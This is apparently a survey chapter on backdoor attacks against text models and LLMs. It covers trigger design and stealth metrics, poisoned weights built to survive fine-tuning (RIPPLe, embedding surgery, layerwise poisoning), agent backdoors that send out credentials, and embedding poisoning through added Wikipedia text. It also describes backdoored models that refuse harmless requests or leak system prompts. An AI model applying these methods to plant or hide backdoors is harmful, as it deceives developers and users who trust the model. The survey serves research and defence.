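Chen, Salem and colleagues compared triggers of different sizes on three sets of reviews. They used LSTMs for two sets and BERT for the third, SST-5, which contains sentences from film reviews graded from very negative to very positive. In their main experiments they added a triggered copy of every training example, so half of the final training set was poisoned, more than most data contributors could arrange. On SST-5 they also looked for the lowest poisoning rate that worked. With a fixed word or sentence as the trigger, poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate of 100%, while their less conspicuous triggers needed 3% to 6% to exceed 90%.

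The smallest trigger was a misspelling, such as "ideal" for "ideas" at the end of a sentence. A less visible version used control or zero-width characters, which don't appear on screen. The tokenizer doesn't recognise a word that contains them and replaces it with an "unknown word" token, which the model learns to associate with the target class. This trigger succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on all three datasets when placed at the end of the text.

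For whole words, Chen, Salem and colleagues confirmed that rare triggers work better, although a common word attracts less attention. To avoid repeating the same trigger word, they also tried replacing a word in each text with a rare synonym. This worked 90.0% to 96.7% of the time when the replaced word was at the end of the text. But the program chose synonyms by the similarity of their vectors, and opposites often have similar vectors, so in one example it changed "Offers a breath of the fresh air" to "Denies a breath of the fresh air".

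The sentence triggers included a proverb, "practice makes perfect", and a change of tense. Changing the verb to the future perfect continuous ("will have been losing") gave success rates of at least 97.3%. With the present perfect, both the success rate and clean accuracy fell by about 10 points on one set of reviews, where 44% of the texts already used that tense. On SST-5, where only 5.3% of the texts used it, the success rate fell by half a point. A grammatical trigger therefore has to be unusual in the victim's data, which an attacker may not have seen.

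The same triggers worked on an English-to-German translation model. When at least 0.6% of its training data was poisoned, the model translated sentences containing a trigger and added a German sentence that the attacker had chosen. Three of the four types of trigger tested succeeded more than 90% of the time, with almost no loss of translation quality.

### Triggers without a trigger word

In *Hidden Killer*, the trigger is the structure of the sentence. Qi, Li and colleagues used a model that rewrites sentences in a requested structure. From the 20 structures it handled best, they picked the one that was rarest in the victim model's training data. It consists of a subordinate clause, a comma, then a subject and verb. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." They gave the rewritten sentences the target label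 and trained the victim model on them and the remaining clean examples.

BERT learned this trigger with success rates of 98.2% to 99.9% on three tasks, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. But Qi, Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples, ten times the share that sufficed for a fixed sentence in film reviews. Rarity mattered here too, since choosing a structure found in 32% of the training sentences instead of 0.01% lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.9% and clean accuracy from 90.4% to 86.6%. The chosen structure may be rare only in these datasets, because people often begin sentences with "when" or "if".

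In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used writing style as the trigger. A style transfer model rewrote training sentences to resemble the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, song lyrics or Romantic poetry. The researchers first tested which style the victim model could most easily distinguish from the original sentences. For BERT on film-review sentences, this was the Bible style, which was also the most effective trigger, with a success rate of 94.7% compared with 72.3% for tweets.

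Across three models and three tasks, the style attack succeeded 90% to 98% of the time, but it reduced clean accuracy by up to 3.4 points, more than inserted words did. The rewriting was also loose, turning "A stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord".

Loose rewriting makes these success rates hard to interpret, because a rewritten sentence can mislead a model that has no backdoor. Qi, Chen and colleagues showed this themselves by rewriting film-review sentences in different styles, with up to 50 attempts each, until an unpoisoned BERT gave a wrong answer. They succeeded for 91.5% of the sentences. Annotators judged that only about half of a sample of the successful rewrites kept the original sentiment, so BERT's "wrong" answer may have been right for the other half. A single biblical paraphrase would fool a clean model less often than 50 attempts would, but some of the backdoor's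 apparent success must come from the paraphrasing.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, go further and argue that the backdoor is not the main reason for the high success rates of style and structure triggers. They propose reporting the difference

$$\text{ASRD} = \text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned model}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean model}},$$

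where ASR is the attack success rate on the same triggered inputs. This is a sensible correction for any trigger, and it matters most for those that rewrite the whole text.

### Hidden from whom?

Researchers call a backdoor stealthy in three senses. It can leave the model's accuracy on clean inputs unchanged, which hides it from a customer who tests the model. The text containing its trigger can look natural, which hides the trigger from people and programs that inspect the inputs. It can also ignore text that only resembles the trigger, so ordinary users don't set it off by accident and report the strange results. Yang and colleagues showed that attacks that preserve clean accuracy very well can fail in one of the other two senses.

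Their measure of naturalness, the detection success rate, uses perplexity, a score that is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. A program deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of the remaining text. Deleting a word that doesn't belong makes the perplexity much lower. The program flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity, and detection succeeds if the trigger is among them. If the trigger is a sentence, the program must flag more than half of its words, since the rest could still activate the backdoor.

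For near misses, Yang and colleagues defined a false triggered rate. In the notation used above, the rate for a fragment $s$ of the trigger is

$$\text{FTR}(s) = \Pr_{x:\,y(x)\neq t}\big[f_\theta(x \oplus s) = t\big],$$

and the rate for the whole trigger is the average over fragments that people might plausibly write. In practice they used five fragments.

One of their triggers was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Inserted into negative film reviews, it succeeded 96.0% of the time. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" succeeded 94.4% of the time, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" 92.7%. A third fragment, which mentioned only the nearby cinema, succeeded 39.6% of the time. On a model without a backdoor, none of them exceeded 7%. The backdoored model had learned to react to a large part of the sentence even without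 the rest, and many honest reviewers write something similar.

Yang and colleagues then designed a trigger that needs several words at once. For film reviews they used "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". They trained the model on poisoned examples containing all three words and on correctly labelled examples containing only two, which taught it to ignore incomplete sets. The only weights they changed were the vectors of the trigger words. The table compares this attack with attacks triggered by a rare word or a fixed sentence.

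| Dataset | Rare word: detected | Fixed sentence: detected | Fixed sentence: false triggers | Combination: detected | Combination: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 99.96% | 0.04% | 63.85% | 1.00% | 8.35% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 99.48% | 0.02% | 55.23% | 0.16% | 4.11% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.28% | 0.01% | 72.02% | 6.68% | 5.50% |
| Twitter (abusive posts) | 69.60% | 0.00% | 88.00% | 0.09% | 8.89% |
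| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 70.36% | 1.16% | 99.23% | 1.92% | 10.27% |

All these attacks had success rates above 95% and kept clean accuracy (or a similar score, for the last two datasets) within about 0.6 points of a clean model's. They are equally good by these two usual measures, but the rare word fails against the filter and the fixed sentence fails with ordinary users.

The near-zero detection rates for sentences are partly due to the rules. A tweet has 17 words on average, so a program that flags a tenth of the words can hardly ever flag more than half of an added sentence. Human readers did much better in an experiment by Qi, Li and colleagues, who mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which ones a machine had altered. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of altered sentences found with the share of picks that were correct,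 and has a maximum of 100. The annotators scored 86.8 for a fixed sentence, 72.5 for a rare word and 9.9 for the structure trigger. The fixed sentence was probably easy to spot because it appeared at random points and kept recurring.

In the same study, a filter that deletes odd words also had little effect on the structure trigger, whose success rate on BERT fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The rare word's success rate fell from 100% to 40.3%.

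Users can set off the combination of words by accident, which the false triggered rate does not capture because it covers only incomplete triggers. The attack worked 95.8% of the time when Yang and colleagues inserted "I and my friends went to the cinema at weekend". An attacker therefore need not repeat a suspicious sentence, but anyone who describes such an outing in a review will activate the backdoor too. The combination was also less durable in one test, where its success rate was 40.2% after a victim used clean film reviews to fine-tune a model poisoned on Yelp. The rare word and the fixed sentence stayed at about 96%.

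### The same triggers in large language models

Attacks on models that write text use much the same triggers. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) assembled a benchmark that includes five data poisoning attacks, each with its own type of trigger. They fine-tuned three Llama models and one Mistral model, released in 2023 and 2024, on poisoned examples. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models for two target behaviours: refusing a harmless request and slanting the sentiment of an answer.

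| Trigger | Refusal | Slanted sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| A single word | 91.5–94.5% | 65.0–92.3% |
| A topic, such as a company under discussion | 90.9–99.0% | 13.8–81.7% |
| A year, such as "2024" | 45.2–93.3% | 5.1–13.2% |
| Several words, any one of which is enough | 89.9–95.9% | 12.1–28.1% |
| Several words, all of which must be present | 82.2–89.6% | 63.3–91.3% |

Without the trigger, these models refused at most 3.5% of the time and slanted at most 6.1% of answers. The main addition to the older kinds of trigger is the topic trigger, which depends on what the user is asking about. Users therefore supply it themselves, as with the name in a film review.

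Li and colleagues suggest that the year worked poorly as a trigger for slanting sentiment because numbers are not distinctive enough in meaning. That can't be the full explanation, since the same type of trigger produced refusals 93.3% of the time in one of the Llama models. How well a trigger works evidently depends on the behaviour attached to it.

They also tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The original Mistral model already complied with 84.5% of the requests, so the 89.8% achieved with a single trigger word is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect. The effect was much clearer in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where compliance rose from 10.5% in the original to 90.9% with the backdoor and its trigger.

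The benchmark compares inputs that contain the trigger with inputs that contain no part of it. For the trigger that requires several words, it therefore omits inputs that contain only some of them, which Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *LoRAScan* as the inputs that should look harmless. They tested their own detector on 75 backdoored adapters from the benchmark. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model.

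Researchers also still test defenses against the older triggers. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes triggers based on sentence structure and writing style, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*.

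## Poisoned weights that survive fine-tuning

In Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign experiment and in Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, the victim kept the early layers of the downloaded network, and those layers carried the backdoor into the new model. People who adapt a text model such as BERT, however, commonly fine-tune all of its weights, which can alter any change the attacker made. Kurita and colleagues looked for a backdoor that would survive such fine-tuning.

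### An objective with the victim's training inside it

The attacker chooses the weights $\theta$ and publishes them. The victim fine-tunes them on clean data, which turns them into new weights, $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$. Let $L_P$ be the poisoning loss, which is low when the model assigns triggered inputs to the target class, and $L_{FT}$ the victim's own loss on clean examples. The attacker wants

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta L_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big),$$

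and also needs $L_{FT}(\mathrm{FT}(\theta_P))$ to be about as low as it would be if the victim had started from honest weights. Otherwise the victim may notice that something is wrong with the checkpoint.

Fine-tuning minimises $L_{FT}$, so the formula contains one optimisation problem inside another. To score a candidate $\theta$ exactly, the attacker would have to run the victim's entire fine-tuning, and to improve $\theta$ by gradient descent, they would have to differentiate through every step of that run. They also don't know the victim's learning rate (the size of the training steps) or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps).

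Kurita and colleagues considered two assumptions about the attacker's data. Under full data knowledge, the attacker has the victim's fine-tuning dataset, which is realistic if the victim uses a public one. Under domain shift, the attacker has only a proxy dataset for a similar task from another domain, such as long IMDb film reviews when the victim will use single sentences from SST-2.

A simple attack minimises $L_P(\theta)$ directly on poisoned examples, as in *BadNets*, and ignores the victim's fine-tuning. Training on poisoned data may damage what the model learned in pretraining, leaving the victim with a less accurate classifier. Fine-tuning may also overwrite the backdoor, an instance of catastrophic forgetting.

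### Gradients that pull against each other

Both problems arise when the two losses call for opposite changes to the weights. A single fine-tuning step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$. Expanding the poisoning loss around $\theta$ gives

$$L_P\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big) - L_P(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta) + O(\eta^2).$$

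For a small step, the change in the poisoning loss therefore depends on the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A step that helps the victim's task also lowers the poisoning loss and strengthens the backdoor if the inner product is positive, but weakens the backdoor if it is negative.

If a model has only two weights, with a poisoning loss gradient of $(1, 0.5)$ and a fine-tuning loss gradient of $(-0.8, 0.2)$, the inner product of the gradients is $1 \times (-0.8) + 0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.7$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the victim's step changes the weights by $-0.1 \times (-0.8, 0.2) = (0.08, -0.02)$. The change in the first weight raises the poisoning loss by about 0.08 and the change in the second lowers it by about 0.01, so the loss rises by about 0.07, which matches the formula.

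The method of Kurita and colleagues, Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning or RIPPLe, adds a penalty for negative products. The attacker minimises

$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda\max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example the penalty is $0.7\lambda$, and it would be zero if the product were positive. It pushes the attacker's training towards weights at which the victim's first step will not undo the backdoor. An attacker without the victim's data computes $\nabla L_{FT}$ on the proxy dataset.

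The method relies on rough approximations. Differentiating the penalty exactly requires second derivatives, so Kurita and colleagues treated the fine-tuning gradient as a constant, which did no harm in their preliminary experiments. More importantly, the expansion covers only one small step from the published weights. Fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and both gradients change during them, so a non-negative product at the start guarantees little about the result.

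### Embedding surgery

Text models give the attacker a more durable place to work, the vector of a rare word, which fine-tuning hardly changes. Kurita and colleagues exploited this with a procedure they call embedding surgery:

1. The attacker trains a simple classifier that predicts the class from the words in a text and gives each word a weight. They adjust the weights in favour of frequent words, which are more likely to indicate the same class in other domains, and take the ten words that score highest for the target class.
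2. They fine-tune a model on clean data and average the vectors that it holds for those ten words.
3. They put this average into the trigger word's row of the embedding layer, and only then run RIPPLe.

For positive film reviews on IMDb, the ten words included "great", "excellent", "wonderful", "loved" and "7", the last presumably from reviewers' ratings. After the surgery, the rest of the network receives "cf" as a sort of generic word of praise, so it has much less left to learn during RIPPLe training.

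### Experiments with BERT

Kurita and colleagues tested the attack on sentiment, toxicity and spam classifiers. The target classes were "positive", "not toxic" and "not spam", so in the last two cases the attacker is trying to evade a filter. The triggers were five rare strings, including "cf" and "mn". They inserted one into each film-review sentence, three into each potentially toxic post and 30 into each email, because the texts averaged 11, 32 and 328 words respectively. The simulated victim fine-tuned all of BERT's weights for three passes through the clean data, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 32 examples.

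The table gives attack success rates after this fine-tuning. "Plain poisoning" is the shortcut that ignores the victim's training.

| Victim's task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | The victim's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Amazon | 100% | 100% | 100% |
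| Toxicity (OffensEval) | The victim's | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Toxicity | Twitter | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Spam (Enron) | The victim's | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam | Lingspam | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

With IMDb as the proxy, plain poisoning nearly failed and cut clean accuracy to 83.1%, from 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. RIPPLe reached an attack success rate of 99.8% with a clean accuracy of 92.7%. This is the strongest evidence for RIPPLe, but it is the exception among the sentiment results. With the other two proxies, plain poisoning survived the standard fine-tuning recipe completely, so an attacker needed no special technique. RIPPLe's advantage there was about one or two points of clean accuracy.

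Spam detection was much harder to attack. Plain poisoning appears to succeed, but the classifier's F1 score on clean emails was 41.0, compared with 99.0 for an unpoisoned model, so it was probably labeling nearly everything legitimate. With the victim's own data, RIPPLe and surgery kept the clean score at 98.8 and got 57.8% of spam through. With Lingspam as the proxy, the success rate was slightly higher, but the clean score fell to 68.8, which any user would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is hard to disguise because it has such clear signs, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers.

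In a further sentiment test, the triggers were the names of five companies: Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia. The attack succeeded every time, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its apparent reputation. But the victim in this test fine-tuned on film reviews, where these names rarely appear. Fine-tuning on business news would update the names' vectors much more, and the backdoor might not survive as well.

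### The victim's learning rate

The perfect scores for sentiment depended on the victim's training settings. Kurita and colleagues varied these one at a time for the full method, with the victim's own data. Adding weight decay or switching to a simpler optimiser did not change the success rate, and reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 lowered it only to 99.7%. Raising the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ lowered it to 65.0%.

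They then combined the higher learning rate with the smaller batches and tested each part of the method separately. Under these settings, the attack success rate on an unpoisoned model is 6.3%.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Surgery only | Surgery, then plain poisoning | Surgery, then RIPPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's | 39.5% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
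| Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 32.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 32.7% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

The full method did best in three of the four cases. In the fourth, plain poisoning after surgery had a slightly higher success rate but lower clean accuracy (89.8% against 91.6%). RIPPLe without surgery beat plain poisoning in only two cases, so the evidence for the gradient penalty alone is mixed. The surgery has to come first, because performing it after RIPPLe gave success rates of 25.7% to 38.0%. Surgery without poisoned training reached at least 30%, which suggests that an attack could work by changing only a word's vector.

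The toxicity backdoor survived fine-tuning better, with success rates of 81.7% to 100% under the same settings. On XLNet, another pretrained text model, the full method had success rates of only 28.3% to 40.2% for sentiment, compared with 12.9% for an unpoisoned model.

An attacker cannot easily compensate by guessing the victim's learning rate. When Kurita and colleagues also poisoned the weights at the higher rate, the success rate improved only with IMDb, where training broke down and clean accuracy fell to chance. They suggest that victims could protect themselves by fine-tuning at a rate close to the point where training becomes unstable. However, the harsher settings lowered even the unpoisoned sentiment model's accuracy by two points, and the poisoned model still misclassified at least half of the triggered reviews.

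### Poisoning the lower layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, gave a different explanation for why the backdoor fades. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the output of the last layer, so it mostly changes the upper layers. Fine-tuning mostly changes these layers too, and so overwrites the weights that hold the backdoor. An attacker should therefore place the backdoor in the lower layers, which fine-tuning changes less.

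Other studies of BERT support the premise. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers, and *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that the lower layers change much less, although they do change. But when Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to analyse grammatical structure, most of the model changed, so a backdoor in the lower layers would presumably be less likely to survive such fine-tuning.

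BERT places a special token at the start of every text, and classifiers normally read that token's vector after the last layer. Li and colleagues instead attached the same small classifier $c$ to this vector at every layer. With $h_i(x)$ for the vector at layer $i$, they minimised

$$\sum_i \Big[ L\big(c(h_i(x \oplus \tau)),\, t\big) + L\big(c(h_i(x)),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where $L$ is the ordinary classification loss. Every layer has to respond to the trigger, including the first.

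They poisoned BERT at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and had the victim fine-tune at $10^{-4}$, which is five times as high. Each text contained one trigger. The attack success rates on unpoisoned models were 8.9% for SST-2 and 8.6% for IMDb.

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe, no surgery | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
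| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDb | IMDb | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |

At this speed the older attacks' success rates were barely distinguishable from the ordinary error rate, while the layerwise backdoor still worked about half the time on SST-2. Text length partly explains the poor result in the last row, because inserting ten triggers per IMDb review raised it to 55.7%. Li and colleagues also located the backdoor after fine-tuning by classifying texts from each layer's vector in turn. The lower layers still reacted to the trigger, and the effect faded only in the top few.

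The comparison is unfair to the earlier attack because Li and colleagues left out embedding surgery, the part that helped most at high learning rates. They excluded it because it changes word vectors directly. Their own attack also lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.5% to 89.5%. But a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ is twice the highest rate they describe as normal for BERT, so most victims' fine-tuning would be less likely to remove the backdoor.

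Li and colleagues also trained a version that responds only when two strings, such as "cf" and "bb", appear together. This defeats the scan proposed by Kurita and colleagues, which tests words one at a time. On SST-2, the pair succeeded 54.5% of the time, only slightly less often than a single string. In the spam tests, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the pair worked better than a single string, succeeding 72.4% of the time against 48.4% when attacker and victim both used Enron. Li and colleagues guess that learning a connection between two strings has a stronger effect on the weights.

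### Does fine-tuning clean a model?

Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor and sometimes nearly removes it, but a victim who doesn't know the trigger has no good way to tell. They can't measure the attack success rate, and clean accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor remains. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model with a backdoor that makes it reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input meets a condition on its length. After fine-tuning to classify news, the model scored 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model given the same training, but it still leaked the prompt about 40% of the time when triggered.

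The most optimistic results come from image models. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into vectors for other classifiers to use. One pass through the data reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%. For a classifier with a BadNets backdoor, 100 passes at an ordinary learning rate reduced it from 94.5% to 22.1%, while three passes with a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell reduced it to 9.6%, with little loss of accuracy. Kurita and colleagues likewise found in BERT that large training steps weaken the backdoor.

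However, attacks on encoders are normally designed for victims who leave the encoder unchanged, so this one was poorly suited to a victim who retrained the encoder. The cleaned models may also have kept part of the backdoor. An attacker who could poison one of the classifiers again needed only two passes through poisoned data to restore the backdoor, compared with seven to plant it in a clean model.

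Many people now adapt large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes the downloaded weights even less. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction, so that the layer uses $W + sBA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries and $s$ is a scaling factor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) poisoned two BERT-type models and a LLaMA model, then used LoRA to adapt them to three tasks with clean data. The attack success rate afterwards was between 84.2% and 100% in every case.

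Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more, but very unevenly. On the two sentiment tasks, attack success rates still ranged from 9.4% to 99.6%. The third task was judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The attacker had only film-review sentences with sentiment labels, yet at least 98.3% of triggered inputs still got the target label. Victims are evidently not safe just because their task differs from the one the attacker had in mind.

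Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's corrections are too weak, rather than too simple, to override the backdoor. For a single linear classifier, they prove that the correction defeats the trigger once its scaling factor exceeds

$$s^\star = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

Here $\sigma_{pre}$ is the largest factor by which the original weights can stretch an input, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the largest factor for the correction $BA$. $\rho_{bd}$ measures how strongly the original weights push a triggered input towards the target class, and $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measures how much more the correction responds to the real task than to the trigger. In the trained models $\sigma_\Delta$ was far smaller than $\sigma_{pre}$, which puts the threshold out of reach. Scaling up the correction eventually removed the backdoor, but very large scaling factors also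 reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

#### Attackers who prepare for it

Whether the attacker has planned for fine-tuning matters at least as much as how the victim fine-tunes the model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) applied RIPPLe's idea to the trigger. They searched for trigger tokens that make the gradients of the poisoned and clean tasks point in similar directions, then poisoned the model as usual. They tested three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using a backdoor that made the models refuse to answer.

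Clean fine-tuning on the attacker's target task reduced the success rate of an ordinary rare-token trigger from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the middle one and from 46% to 0% in the largest. The optimised trigger's success rate stayed at 100% in all three models, and at 99% or 100% after further training on programming and mathematics.

During that further training, the victim also repeated some clean examples of the original task, a common precaution to keep the model from forgetting it. This helped preserve the backdoor too. When Cui and colleagues left these examples out for the largest model, accuracy on the original task fell from 87.8% to 80.8% and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67%.

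The theory behind these attacks is less well supported than their results. The two gradients had a similarity of 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the optimised one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both numbers are positive, so by the first-order argument fine-tuning should have strengthened both backdoors, yet the ordinary one lost 30 points. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the output of the last layer rather than for all the weights, which may account for some of the discrepancy. A single measurement before training also can't show how the gradients change later.

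*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether backdoors survive further training in coding agents, language models that carry out programming tasks by running commands. A comment in a file triggers the agent to send a file of credentials to the attacker. The victim fine-tunes the model on clean records of successful work, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for good solutions to the tasks it attempts. The paper compares an ordinary backdoor with one whose attacker had trained the model further to strengthen its response to the trigger and to align the backdoor's gradient with that of clean training.

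| Model size (weights) | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Prepared: after fine-tuning | Prepared: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor initially had a 100% success rate in all three models. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and subsequent reinforcement learning removed essentially none of what remained. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, likewise found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks without removing a backdoor. An agent that gives away its credentials one in every 14 times it encounters the trigger is still a serious problem, even though a 7% success rate would be poor for an attack on a sentiment classifier.

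The victim's training data also matters. Another 3,100 updates on the same data only reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 17%. From nearly the same starting point, 3,100 updates on new data reduced it to 2%. The new data also consisted of failed attempts rather than successful ones, so its novelty may not fully explain the larger drop. In an earlier experiment, where some of the attacker's data overlapped with the victim's, even the ordinary backdoor kept a 40% success rate after fine-tuning.

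Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who tested the checkpoint before adapting it would therefore have had good reason to reject it.

Fine-tuning meant to disrupt a backdoor is no more predictable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that tries to overwrite an unknown backdoor by installing a known one. Over 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter agent, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the old trigger kept some or all of its effect, or began to set off the new backdoor's behaviour instead. Training the agent to ignore the new trigger then removed almost all of the remaining backdoors.

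Fine-tuning can even activate the attack. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave well as published but badly on any input after fine-tuning. Because no trigger has to appear in the input, this is not a backdoor in the usual sense, but the attacker faces the same two-level problem that Kurita and colleagues posed. Gloaguen and colleagues tackled it more directly, by simulating 50 steps of a victim's fine-tuning during every step of their own training.

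One of their models, with 3 billion weights, complied with 3.1% of harmful requests when published, slightly less than the unpoisoned original (4.4%). After fine-tuning on each of four harmless datasets, it complied with 55.5% to 94.7%, compared with 11.0% to 42.7% for the original after the same training. A victim who tested the model's safety only before fine-tuning would have missed this increase. In another test, the hidden behaviour was advertising a product, and it hardly appeared after fine-tuning on one of the four datasets, so this attack too depends on the victim's choices.

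## Poisoned word embeddings

Kurita and colleagues gave the trigger word a new vector to prepare for the poisoned training. Later attackers put the entire backdoor into the vector, overwriting only one row of a finished model's embedding layer.

Researchers also use "poisoned embeddings" for an attack in which someone adds text to a public source such as Wikipedia to distort the word vectors that other people later learn from it. Despite the shared name, this attack requires different access from modifying a model's embeddings directly, and it calls for different defences.

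### Changing a word's meaning by adding text

Before BERT, developers often got word vectors from a separate program, such as GloVe or word2vec, which reads a large body of text and produces one fixed vector for each word. They used these vectors in search engines, classifiers and translation dictionaries. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who can add text to the training data can choose which words a given word's vector will be close to.

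GloVe starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together, with more weight for pairs that are closer. If $C_{uv}$ is the weighted count for the words $u$ and $v$, GloVe looks for vectors and offsets that satisfy

$$w_u \cdot c_v + b_u + b'_v \approx \log C_{uv}$$

for as many pairs as possible. Each word has two vectors, $w$ for its role as a word and $c$ for its role as context, and GloVe adds them to get the final one. The offsets $b_u$ and $b'_v$ absorb the effect of common words, which occur near almost everything. Users then compare words by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

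Two words can end up close together in an embedding because they often occur side by side, like "polar" and "bear" (first-order proximity), or because they occur near the same other words (second-order proximity), like "horrible" and "terrible", which rarely appear together. In a GloVe model trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", although it ranked only 3,675th among words by how strongly they co-occur with "horrible".

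An attacker can't easily work backwards from a desired vector to the text that would produce it, because training the vectors is a long optimisation. Schuster and colleagues avoided this by finding a formula that predicts the similarity of two words' vectors directly from counts of how often words occur together. For GloVe, the formula averages two terms. One increases with the number of times the two words occur together, and the other is the cosine similarity between their complete lists of adjusted counts. Across 250,000 word pairs, the formula's correlation with the real similarities was only 0.56, but the attacker only needs text that raises the formula's value for a chosen pair to also bring that pair's vectors closer together.

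The attacker uses the formula to decide which co-occurrences to add, then writes strings of up to 11 words that contain them. Schuster and colleagues tested this on 100 random pairs of fairly common words, adding at most 1,250 strings per pair to all of English Wikipedia. Against GloVe, the attack moved the median rank of one word among the other's neighbours from 192,073, in a vocabulary of 400,000, to 2. Against word2vec, the median rank went from 182,550 to 37, or to 10 with twice as many strings. An attacker who planned with only a random tenth of Wikipedia did just as well against GloVe.

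#### Effects on other systems

The altered vectors misled systems that the attacker had never seen. Some search engines expand a query with the nearest neighbours of its words, so a job applicant could try to make a meaningless string, such as a made-up username, a neighbour of "iOS". Schuster and colleagues simulated this with about 2,000 résumés and 18 technical terms. The made-up string became the nearest neighbour of 17 terms, with an average of 661 added strings. When the search engine added one neighbour per query word, successful attacks moved the median rank of the applicant's résumé from 88 to 1 for queries of the term alone, and from 103 to 6 for full job titles.

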